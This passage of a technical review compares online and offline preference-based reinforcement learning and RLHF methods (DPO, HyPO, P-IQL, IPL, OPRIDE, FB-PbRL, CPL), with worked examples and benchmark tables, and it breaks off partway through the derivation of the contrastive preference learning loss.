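where μ is the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If μ sometimes takes every action that π takes, the weighted average over old recordings is correct in expectation.

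However, its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose each step offers two actions. In every state, the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Each ratio is 1.4 or 0.6, so the average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is (1.96 + 0.36)/2 = 1.16. Over H steps, the average squared weight is 1.16^H, and the variance of the weight is 1.16^H - 1. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded episodes by the average squared weight gives the number of equally informative fresh episodes.

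| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | Fresh episodes that 10,000 recordings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 8,621 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2,267 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 514 |
| 50 | 1,671 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.8 million | 0.004 |

At 100 steps, a recording with 50 of each action has a weight of about 0.00016. The new policy typically takes the first action 70 times. A recording with 70 first actions has a weight of about 3,700, but only one recording in 25,000 has that many, so a dataset of a few thousand will usually contain none. If returns are positive, the estimate will then usually be much too low.

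The two policies in this example are similar, and no single ratio exceeds 1.4, so state–action coverage is excellent. A learner that estimates values one step at a time could use these recordings well. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate. PPO reuses only very recent samples, weights them by single-step ratios, and limits how far the policy can move before collecting new ones.

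A small KL divergence does not guarantee small weights either. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the largest ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence. For instance, an answer might have probability 5% under the policy and be 22,000 times less probable under the reference, while the KL divergence is only 0.45.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective has a bounded ratio to the reference policy, between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The paper treats a response as a single action, so these bounds don't depend on the number of tokens. The upper bound is about 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

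### Rewards for behaviour that nobody has compared

When behaviour differs from that in the recorded comparisons, a reward model's scores depend on how the network extrapolates, and a learner that maximizes those scores favours behaviour the model overrates. Suppose a robot arm can choose among 100 unfamiliar, equally good movements, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The movement with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.25 on average.

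Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured how this problem develops during training. They trained a preference model on a fixed dataset and used it to label responses from a language model as that model learned. The labels became less accurate as the responses became less like those in the dataset.

Fresh samples help here even if nobody labels them. The KL divergence from the reference is an average over the current policy's responses, so a trainer who samples those responses can measure the divergence and penalize it. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the two-stage method's policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a loose but finite limit of 20.

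Offline DPO has no such limit, although its derivation starts from the same penalty. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, only two of which the reference policy ever gives. If training lowers the probabilities of these two by the same factor, the difference between their log ratios doesn't change, so the DPO loss doesn't either. The lost probability goes to the third answer. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in both implied rewards is enough to give the third answer a probability of 9.5%, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

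Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, then scaling down its probabilities for the recorded responses to a prompt and distributing the remaining probability among the unrecorded ones in any way gives another policy that minimizes the loss.

Shifting towards answers outside the dataset may improve the policy if the model generalizes well. In another example by Song and colleagues, three answers lie on a line in feature space and the dataset lacks the best one. DPO can still learn to favour it by extrapolating from the other two. They prove that DPO needs a reference policy that covers the answers of every possible policy, while the two-stage method with bounded rewards needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

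### What new comparisons can reveal

Testing a reward model on held-out recorded comparisons can miss errors, because behaviour missing from the training set is also missing from the test set. The model can predict every held-out comparison correctly and still be wrong about what the new policy does.

The earlier example of two controllers that always tie had this problem. If the laboratory can run the arm, it can make a new recording of two firm movements and have annotators compare it with an old recording of one firm and one gentle movement. Annotators will prefer the new recording 73% of the time if firm movements earn the reward and 27% of the time if gentle ones do. About twenty comparisons would usually be enough to show which kind of movement earns the reward.

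The labels on fresh samples have to contain new information about what people want. If the existing reward model labels the new episodes, the learner gets samples suited to the current policy, but the model's mistakes remain. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the start of training, their policies still collected new episodes but got no new human judgements.

### Online and offline training of language models

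In most studies of language models, "online" training means that the current model writes new responses during training. People do not necessarily judge those responses. Tang and colleagues used this distinction to test whether fresh samples help without new information about preferences.

A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human annotators, relabelled four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these comparisons. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on the same comparisons, then used it to label pairs of fresh responses. Both minimized the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that moves the difference between two log ratios towards a fixed target.

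The online runs generally had higher win rates than the offline runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with larger gaps for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The online runs did better even though Tang and colleagues used one fixed configuration for them and tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs.

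They then saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on them. This made little difference on three datasets but nearly closed the gap on chat. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples apparently need only be close to the current policy, not match it exactly. A dataset that contains the right responses may not be enough if training uses them at the wrong time.

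#### Fresher responses or better ones

Fresh samples are closer to the policy than the original dataset is, and they also tend to be better, because the policy usually improves during training. To separate these two effects, Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of fully trained online policies, with labels from the 11-billion-parameter model. Training on these responses improved the starting model only slightly, and data that resembled the starting model's own output worked better. In this experiment, at least, high quality did not make up for a lack of closeness to the policy. However, two excellent responses may differ little, which would make comparing them less informative.

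Song and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh samples in another way. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on the original comparisons with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to penalize KL divergence, so it needs no new preference data and no reward model. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset for general chat.

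| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summary win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summary win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The gain for the smaller Pythia model is uncertain, because win rates varied by about 2.5 points across only three runs. On MT-Bench, Llama scored 8.10 before any of this training, so HyPO merely avoided the drop that DPO caused. HyPO's summaries also had a lower win rate than PPO's. Unlabelled samples seem to close only part of the gap between offline and online training.

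A third study, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), compared supervised learning, on-policy reinforcement learning and contrastive losses. According to the study, on-policy sampling and lowering the probability of rejected responses both help because they are mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate probability on a few good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Song and colleagues summarize the study as concluding that combining a contrastive loss with interactive training works best in practice.

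These studies used models that are small or early by current standards. Kim and colleagues used a newer one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned on demonstrations. They first trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second version, they had the starting model write several responses to each prompt and replaced the preferred response with the one a reward model scored highest. They made a third version the same way, using responses from the second.

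The second version beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, and the third beat the second in 52.1% and the first in 58.6%. This is consistent with the earlier results, but each step changed several things at once. The new responses came from the current model, were the best of several and reflected the judgement of a separate reward model. The third version also had an extra round of training. The experiment supports the procedure as a whole but provides little evidence of how much of the gain came from on-policy sampling.

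Kim and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model in which policies are normal distributions. Picking the best of several samples makes learning easier when the policy is far from its target. Near the target, it gives at most three quarters of the curvature that ordinary sampling gives, which can slow learning. Better samples may therefore help most early in training.

### Starting from recordings and adding a few comparisons

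If the laboratory can collect some new interactions, it can start from its recordings and use the new comparisons to resolve what the recordings leave uncertain. The theory is simplest for one-step problems.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that first collects comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fits a reward, and then collects more comparisons using the resulting policy. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε), up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the reference policy's coverage. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of comparisons needed at the start, but it does not multiply the number needed for each later improvement.

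Wu and colleagues show that the learner needs no special exploration strategy in this setting. In each round, it compares a response from its current best policy with one from the reference policy, then refits its preference model to all the data. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, compared with √T in the earlier guarantee for general preferences. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. But the bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), so it is very weak when the KL penalty is small.

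#### Sampling from what the recordings leave uncertain

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies full MDPs with unknown rewards and transitions. Its algorithm, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL), first uses a fixed set of compared episodes to form a probability distribution over possible reward functions and transition models, then repeats four steps.

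1. Draw two combinations of reward function and transition model from the distribution.
2. Compute the best policy for each combination.
3. Run each policy for one episode and ask a rater which episode is better.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and the observed transitions.

The two policies will be much the same if the recordings already determine how to act. Otherwise, they will tend to differ where the data are ambiguous, and the new comparison addresses that ambiguity. After the last round, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions.

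Agnihotri and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the final policy's expected shortfall is at most of the order of √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and H steps. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. The bound also includes a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of recorded comparisons if the rater is reliable enough. This factor needs caution because it does not account for how many different states the recordings cover. Recording the same comparison a thousand times would make it tiny but teach the learner nothing more about the rest of the task.

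Exact updates are too difficult for most problems, so the practical version of PSPL refits the model twice, each time with random subsets of the comparisons and random changes to the prior. In two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, it had lower regret than two other online preference methods, but one of them had no access to the offline data, so that comparison is uneven. PSPL also beat DPO and IPO, but they received no new comparisons, so some of its advantage comes from the extra data. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between generated images, PSPL's images scored higher than those from the online method that could use the offline data.

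#### Starting from an expert

Recorded demonstrations can also provide a starting policy through behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to imitate the recorded actions. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) follows behaviour cloning with a limited search guided by comparisons.

The BRIDGE algorithm keeps only policies whose distribution over episodes is close to the cloned policy's. The permitted distance between the distributions shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. From the remaining policies, BRIDGE repeatedly chooses the pair with the highest uncertainty, runs both and collects a preference between the resulting episodes. It then removes the policies that the preferences rule out.

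Macuglia and colleagues bound the total shortfall over T rounds by the order of

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ_min),

up to logarithmic factors, where γ_min is the lowest frequency with which the expert visits any state–action pair that it visits at all. With 200 rounds, going from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations reduces the first term by 59% and the second by 68%. In two discrete and two continuous simulated tasks, with 20 runs each, BRIDGE had a lower total shortfall than either cloning alone or preference learning without demonstrations.

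The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. With enough of them, imitation alone would solve the task, so the bound goes to zero as n grows. A laboratory with recordings from mediocre controllers cannot make this assumption. More recordings would narrow the search around mediocre behaviour and could exclude the best policy. Macuglia and colleagues found that less optimal demonstrations help less, and that too small a permitted distance can rule out the best policy.

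Staying close to an expert also limits how much the arm experiments, but it does not guarantee safety. BRIDGE measures closeness with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.1, the policy can still do something in 2% of episodes that the expert never does, which is too often if that behavior breaks the gripper.

### When the policy cannot be run

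A language model can write thousands of bad answers during training with little harm, as long as nobody acts on them. Macuglia and colleagues note that a robot learning from scratch may damage its hardware, or lose its users' trust, long before it has enough experience. They add that exploration is also risky in health care and industrial processes.

A hospital may have years of treatment records, but it can't let a half-trained policy choose doses for patients. Doctors could still compare pairs of recorded cases, and their new judgements might correct a reward model that misrepresents what they value. But these comparisons would not show how patients respond to a dose that nobody prescribed. A simulator could predict those responses, but it would depend on the same records or on medical knowledge from elsewhere.

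Collecting some fresh samples is more feasible with a physical robot. The laboratory might allow a few dozen supervised, low-speed runs of its arm for policies that already look good on the recorded data. Until then, training has to be offline.

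## Methods that learn a reward or value function from offline comparisons

A laboratory that must train offline usually has far more recordings than comparisons. Methods that learn a reward or value function can use the comparisons to learn about what people want and the remaining recordings to learn how the arm moves.

### P-IQL: a learned reward followed by offline reinforcement learning

Preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL) is the usual offline form of the two-stage method and the baseline for newer methods such as CPL and policy-labeled preference learning (PPL). It fits a Bradley–Terry reward r̂(s,a) and uses it to label every recorded step, including steps that were never compared. It then runs implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021.

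Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by the highest Q-value of any action there. Most of those actions never occur in a fixed dataset, so their Q-values are extrapolations, and the maximum tends to pick one that is too high. IQL avoids this by training three functions on recorded actions only:

- Q minimizes ( r̂(s,a) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) )².
- V minimizes w · ( Q(s,a) − V(s) )², where the weight w is τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.
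- The policy maximizes exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)]/α ) · log π(a|s).

With τ above one half, V lies between the average and the maximum of the recorded actions' Q-values. Suppose half the recordings from some state show a firm grip, with a Q-value of 1, and half a loose grip, with a Q-value of 0. With τ = 0.7, V is 0.7. If only one recording in ten showed the firm grip, V would be 0.21, so a rare good action raises the value only a little.

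The policy imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. If α = 1/3 and both grips are equally common in the data, the firm grip gets 20 times the weight of the loose one, and the policy chooses it 95% of the time.

Keeping Q and V separate also helps when transitions are random. Q is trained with a squared error, so it averages over the next states that followed the same action, and one lucky transition doesn't make a bad action look good. Only V is fitted towards higher values, using Q-values that already average over this randomness.

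#### How errors in the reward spread

IQL avoids invented values for unrecorded actions, but it does not protect against wrong rewards for recorded ones. Suppose r̂ is 0.02 too high whenever the gripper hovers near the handle. With γ = 0.99, the value of hovering forever is too high by 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which is twice the reward for opening the drawer. The policy step then magnifies the error, because with α = 1/3 an error of 1 in an action's advantage changes its weight by a factor of 20.

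Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, blame this cascade for the unstable results of two-stage methods. They found that P-IQL can do worse if the reward model trains for too few or too many steps, and choosing the right number usually requires extra comparisons for validation. Results also depend heavily on implementation. On one dataset of a hopping robot, an earlier implementation of P-IQL scored 11.6 and theirs scored 70.2, probably because they tuned the reward model carefully and trained it on random parts of the compared segments. The standard deviation of their score across five runs was still 35.

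### Inverse preference learning: the reward inside the Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh's own method, inverse preference learning (IPL), has no reward network. It rearranges the equation that defines Q:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, and vice versa. The learner can therefore replace r̂ in the Bradley–Terry model with r_Q, the reward implied by Q, and adjust Q until r_Q predicts the comparisons. It alternates this step with IQL's update of V, which also uses recordings that were not compared, and obtains the policy by the same weighted imitation as P-IQL.

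The same equation appeared in the derivation of multi-step DPO, which split Q into a log ratio and V(s). IPL keeps the values that DPO drops, so it can compare segments that start in different states or stop early. In the two clips, the arm either holds the handle, with a 0.9 chance of eventual success, or lets go, with a 0.3 chance. Without discounting, the implied rewards are 0.9 − 0.9 and 0.3 − 0.3, both zero, so IPL can fit a tie between the clips without assigning the same value to letting go and holding on. Hejna and Sadigh show that a version of IPL with a KL penalty reduces to DPO in the one-step case with a shared context.

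Like other methods that learn Q-values, IPL works with data from any policy. The expectation in its equation is taken only over the next state, so the learner needs neither the behaviour policy's probabilities nor importance weights. It still needs coverage, because the Q-value of an action missing from the data is a guess.

#### Why the implied reward needs a penalty

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't affect comparisons of equally long segments, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value in a task that never ends, or 100c when γ = 0.99. Unless something else fixes c, the Q-values can keep growing during training. IPL therefore adds a penalty to its loss, equal to λ times the average squared implied reward over both compared and uncompared steps. When Hejna and Sadigh removed this penalty, the score on the hopping robot dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

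IPL provably finds the optimal policy for the reward that minimizes this penalized loss, provided that states and actions are finite and the penalty covers every state–action pair. However, this reward may not be the true one. In the corridor where each step has a reward of −1, all clips of equal length tie, so a reward of 0 everywhere minimizes the penalized loss. Under that reward, reaching the goal has no advantage.

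#### One recorded next state

The proof also uses the exact expectation E[V(s′)], but a recording contains only one next state for each step. Using that state's value instead is harmless in ordinary Q-learning, where the squared error averages out the randomness in the next state. In IPL, the sampled value first passes through the logistic function, so the randomness no longer averages out.

A variation on the safe action and the gamble shows the effect. The safe action leads to a state worth 0. The gamble leads to a state worth 2.2 with probability 0.9 or −19.8 with probability 0.1, which averages 0, but it costs 1.2 more immediately. Its Q-value is therefore 1.2 lower. Annotators who compare one-step clips by the reward inside them choose the gamble 23% of the time. With the exact expectation, IPL recovers the difference of −1.2. With sampled next states, the difference x that fits the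 labels best satisfies

0.9 · logistic(x − 2.2) + 0.1 · logistic(x + 19.8) = 0.23,

which gives x = 0.43. IPL would then prefer the gamble, and more data would not help. P-IQL avoids this particular error because its reward model makes no use of the next state's value. IPL could avoid it by learning a separate estimate of E[V(s′)] from the recordings, at the cost of another network. In most simulated robot benchmarks, the same command in the same state always has the same result, so the problem doesn't show up there.

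Removing the reward network seems to make training steadier. Across the eight datasets with human labels described below, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.8 for IPL and 8.2 for P-IQL. IPL can also work with very small networks. With about 14,000 parameters and 500 scripted comparisons, IPL scored 90 on opening a drawer and P-IQL scored 13. But P-IQL scored higher on pressing a button, 74 to 66, and with full-sized networks the two methods scored about the same on the drawer. IPL is also unstable in its own way because its policy and implied reward both change throughout training, and its performance often peaks early.

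### Rewards that depend on more than one step

P-IQL and IPL both assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but people may judge a movement by what came before it. Preference Transformer (2023) computes each step's reward from the steps leading up to it, and weights the steps by how much they seem to matter to the comparison. It can learn, for instance, that annotators like a firm grip after a slow approach but dislike one after a collision.

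This helps predict the comparisons but causes a problem in the second stage. Hejna and Sadigh point out that such methods still use IQL, which assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't include the collision, the same grip has a reward of 1 in some recordings and −1 in others, and IQL learns the average, which is 0 if there are equal numbers of each. A new policy that always approaches slowly would earn 1, but the learned value depends on how often the behaviour policy collided. Adding the history to the state would satisfy the Markov assumption, but the recordings would then cover each longer state less well.

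*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns a reward r̂(s,a | future) that depends on the rest of the segment. It then averages this reward over the futures that can follow s and a, using the uncompared recordings to estimate how likely those futures are.

In the original version of the gamble, this averaging can give the correct score of −1.2 relative to the safe action. The frequencies of wins and losses come from all the recordings, so they stay correct even if the laboratory showed annotators mostly winning gambles. In that case, an ordinary reward model that receives only the state and action would score the gamble too high.

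After the averaging, the reward again depends on a single state and action, so IQL can use it. But the averaging also makes the reward depend on the behaviour policy, because the recorded futures include that policy's later mistakes. If most of the recorded controllers grip the handle well and then let go, a good grip gets a low reward even though a better controller would have opened the drawer.

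### OPRIDE: choosing what to have compared

A laboratory that can't run its robot arm may still be able to ask people about existing recordings. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses these questions one at a time, according to how much each answer could change the policy.

1. Train two reward functions on different resamples of the comparisons so far, and use IQL to learn a value function V₁ or V₂ from each.
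2. Among the recorded segments, find the pair that maximizes |[V₁(σ¹) − V₂(σ¹)] − [V₁(σ²) − V₂(σ²)]|.
3. Ask an annotator to compare the pair, add the answer to the data and repeat.
4. When the budget runs out, label all the recordings with the average of the two rewards and train the final policy with IQL.

If V₁ rates a fast pull at 2 and a slow pull at 1, while V₂ rates them at 0 and 1, the quantity in step 2 is 2, and one comparison can show which function is closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement to choose queries, but between reward models. Two reward models may disagree strongly about movements that no good policy would make, and resolving that disagreement doesn't improve the policy. The method of choosing queries made a large difference in some tasks. On sweeping an object across a table, OPRIDE scored 78.5, compared with 18.2 for a version that used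 reward disagreement and 28.7 for one that picked pairs at random.

In its last step, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of each training batch where the Q-values disagree most. If the next state has an estimated value of 50, its contribution falls from 49.5 to 35, which makes the uncertain action less attractive. This is pessimistic only for positive values. A next state worth −50 would contribute −35 instead of −49.5, and the uncertain action would look better. Yang, Hu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine where zero lies, so an implementation has to enforce that range.

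One test of OPRIDE used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each dataset had 50 episodes from a noisy scripted controller and 950 from a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time. With ten comparisons of 50-step segments, OPRIDE averaged 61.3 over 24 tasks, while the strongest earlier method, information directed reward learning (IDRL), averaged 52.5. On six maze tasks for a four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and IDRL averaged 52.8.

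More comparisons helped considerably in some tasks. On hammering a nail, the score rose from 50 with ten comparisons to 76 with twenty and 80 with a hundred. The procedure retrains its value functions between questions, so annotators must be available throughout, but the arm does not need to run.

### Learning how the world works before asking what people want

A learner can use the recordings to learn which states an action leads to before anyone compares clips. FB-PbRL, a method of this kind by Yang, Hsu and colleagues, starts from the successor measure, which is the discounted number of future visits to each state after taking action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the sum over all states of these discounted visits times the reward in each state. A learner that already knows the visits can therefore compute an action's value for any new reward without planning again.

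A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large, so the forward–backward method approximates it with two networks. F(s,a,z) describes where a policy is heading, and B(s′) describes a state it might visit. Their inner product estimates the visits. The vector z, usually a few hundred numbers, specifies the task:

Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z,

and the policy for that task picks the action with the highest value. Pretraining on recordings without rewards thus produces a whole family of policies, one for each z.

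The comparisons then only have to select a member of the family. If B(σ) is the average of B over a segment, the preference model is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = logistic( z · [B(σ¹) − B(σ²)] ).

With B fixed, this is a logistic regression, which is much easier to fit than a deep reward network. The method in effect fits a linear reward, z · B(s), on features it has already learned, although Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe it as needing no reward model. In their experiments B depends only on the state, so the method can also handle cases like the gamble, with F accounting for how often each outcome occurs.

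General pretraining may not capture the differences that matter for a particular task, so a second phase updates F, B and z together, using both the comparisons and the recordings. Yang, Hsu and colleagues evaluated both versions on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task. The recordings came from an exploration algorithm that sought out unfamiliar states without a task to solve.

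| Domain (four tasks each) | Best earlier preference method | Search for z only | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The scores are average returns. Fine-tuning was essential for the point mass, which has to reach one of four corners. Even the full method scored only 6 on the bottom-right corner. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute this to sparse recordings in that region and too little information in the comparisons.

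The method seems to need few labels. In a related test on the four quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Adding a conventional reward model during fine-tuning, instead of using the comparisons directly, worsened results in all three walking domains. The quadruped average, for example, fell from 847 to 714.

### How much do the benchmarks test?

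In most of these experiments, a program labeled each pair by comparing the sums of the true rewards in the two segments. Such labels are easy to produce and repeatable, but they satisfy the summed-reward assumption by construction. In Hejna and Sadigh's Meta-World experiments, the program always chose the segment with the higher sum. Yang, Hsu and colleagues allowed ties when the sums were close and also tested random errors in up to 20% of labels. Neither the ties nor the random errors resemble the labels of an annotator who judges the quality of decisions or forgets how a clip began.

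A policy's good score may also depend little on the reward used in training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including IQL. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several popular datasets, the resulting policies still performed well, and a few beat policies trained with the true reward.

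The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect recordings. If recordings of a walking robot stop when it falls, the data don't cover what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that lead to such gaps, so it learns to stay upright whatever the reward. Staying upright for longer usually means walking further. Recordings from an expert have a similar effect, because a pessimistic algorithm stays close to them and therefore acts well.

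This advantage largely disappears when the data contain several ways to survive. Li and colleagues found that agents trained with wrong rewards generally fell behind on recordings from many stages of a walking or hopping robot's training. These agents also usually did no better than imitation on a running robot whose episodes all had the same length. IQL was less robust to wrong rewards than the two algorithms with proven pessimism. With zero reward, this is because Q and V are zero everywhere, so every recorded action gets the same weight and IQL becomes behaviour cloning.

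Researchers can check whether good performance on a task depends on an informative reward by running the offline algorithm with an uninformative one. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) did this before choosing its tasks, looking for ones where an all-zero or constant reward performed badly. Yang, Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on seven of OPRIDE's Meta-World tasks.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE, ten comparisons |
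|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

The comparisons clearly helped on coffee push and sweep, but on push and soccer OPRIDE beat the best uninformative reward by less than two points. On push, using zero reward also scored far higher than three earlier preference methods did with ten comparisons (10.6 to 30.7), so a reward learned from too few labels can apparently be worse than a zero reward.

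The push result is puzzling, however, because IQL with zero reward should match behaviour cloning, and Yang, Hu and colleagues report only 1.2 for behaviour cloning on the same task. They write that all the runs used the same offline algorithm, but they say in their appendix that the wrong-reward runs used Li and colleagues' code. A more pessimistic algorithm may therefore account for part of the 57.5.

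#### Results with human labels

Hejna and Sadigh used comparisons that people had made for the Preference Transformer study, with 100 or 500 per dataset. The tasks were to make a robot hop, walk, lift a cube or move a can. For hopping and walking, the "replay" datasets come from a controller's training history, and the "expert" datasets add recordings from the end of training. The data for lifting and moving come from people operating the robot, either a proficient group or one of mixed skill.

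| Dataset | IQL with true reward | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 73.6 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay | 73.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, expert | 107.8 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift, proficient | 96.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Can, proficient | 74.5 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
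| Can, mixed | 56.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Average | 81.5 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

P-IQL with human labels did slightly better on average than IQL with the true reward. This is encouraging for P-IQL but also suggests that several of these datasets are poor tests of reward learning. Another baseline fitted a linear reward to random combinations of the robot's measurements. It scored 99.6 on the walker's expert dataset, close to every other method, but only 10.3 on the replay dataset. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that varied recordings require a better reward. Preference Transformer's more complicated reward brought no overall gain over a well-tuned P-IQL, despite having more than eight times as many parameters.

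FB-PbRL's lead also shrank with human labels. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70 and 89, against 76 and 75 for direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), an earlier method without a reward model. On a button-pressing task, it scored 71 and the best earlier method scored 70. The standard deviations were around 10 points, so only the second pen result looks like a real difference.

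OPRIDE had a clearer advantage in five Atari games, where 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game. It scored 257 to IDRL's 154 in Breakout, and 17.8 to 15.3 in Pong. Each game used up to 750 human comparisons, so these results don't confirm that ten are enough when people do the labelling. The experiment also had no run with an uninformative reward, so it is unclear how much of each score came from the recordings alone.

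## Contrastive preference learning: fitting the policy without a reward function

P-IQL trains a reward model, a Q-function, a value function and a policy, and errors can spread from each to the next. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains only the policy. Hejna and colleagues made this possible by assuming that annotators judge clips by regret instead of summed reward. Under that assumption, the annotators' choices indicate which actions are best, so a learner can fit a policy to them directly.

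### From regret to a loss on the policy

The derivation starts from the regret model, written with optimal advantages. Let σ⁺ be the segment the annotator chose and σ⁻ the other one, and let Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ be sums over their steps. Then

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = logistic( Σ⁺ γᵗ A*(s_t,a_t) − Σ⁻ γᵗ A*(s_t,a_t) ).

The best action in each state must have an optimal advantage of zero. A learner could fit a network to A* the way it fits a reward model, but without a constraint the network will usually violate this requirement. In the corridor, scores that were 1.5 too high made walking back and forth more rewarding than reaching the goal.

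Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning replaces this constraint with one that is easy to satisfy. The policy now maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s_t,a_t) − α log π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

In the multi-step derivation of DPO, Q − V equalled the size of the penalty times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, the reference drops out, which leaves

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s), or π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α).

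The constraint on the advantages is now that the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which every policy network satisfies by construction. With α = 1, an action the optimal policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −4.6.

The last step is to substitute α log π for A* in the preference model, with the policy in training in place of the unknown optimal one. The loss for one comparison is

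−log logistic( α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) − α Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) ).

Suppose α and γ are both 1 and the clips are two steps long. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the actions in the chosen clip, and 0.5 and 0.2 to those in the other. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the model predicts the annotator's choice with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in the chosen clip more probable relative to those in the other.

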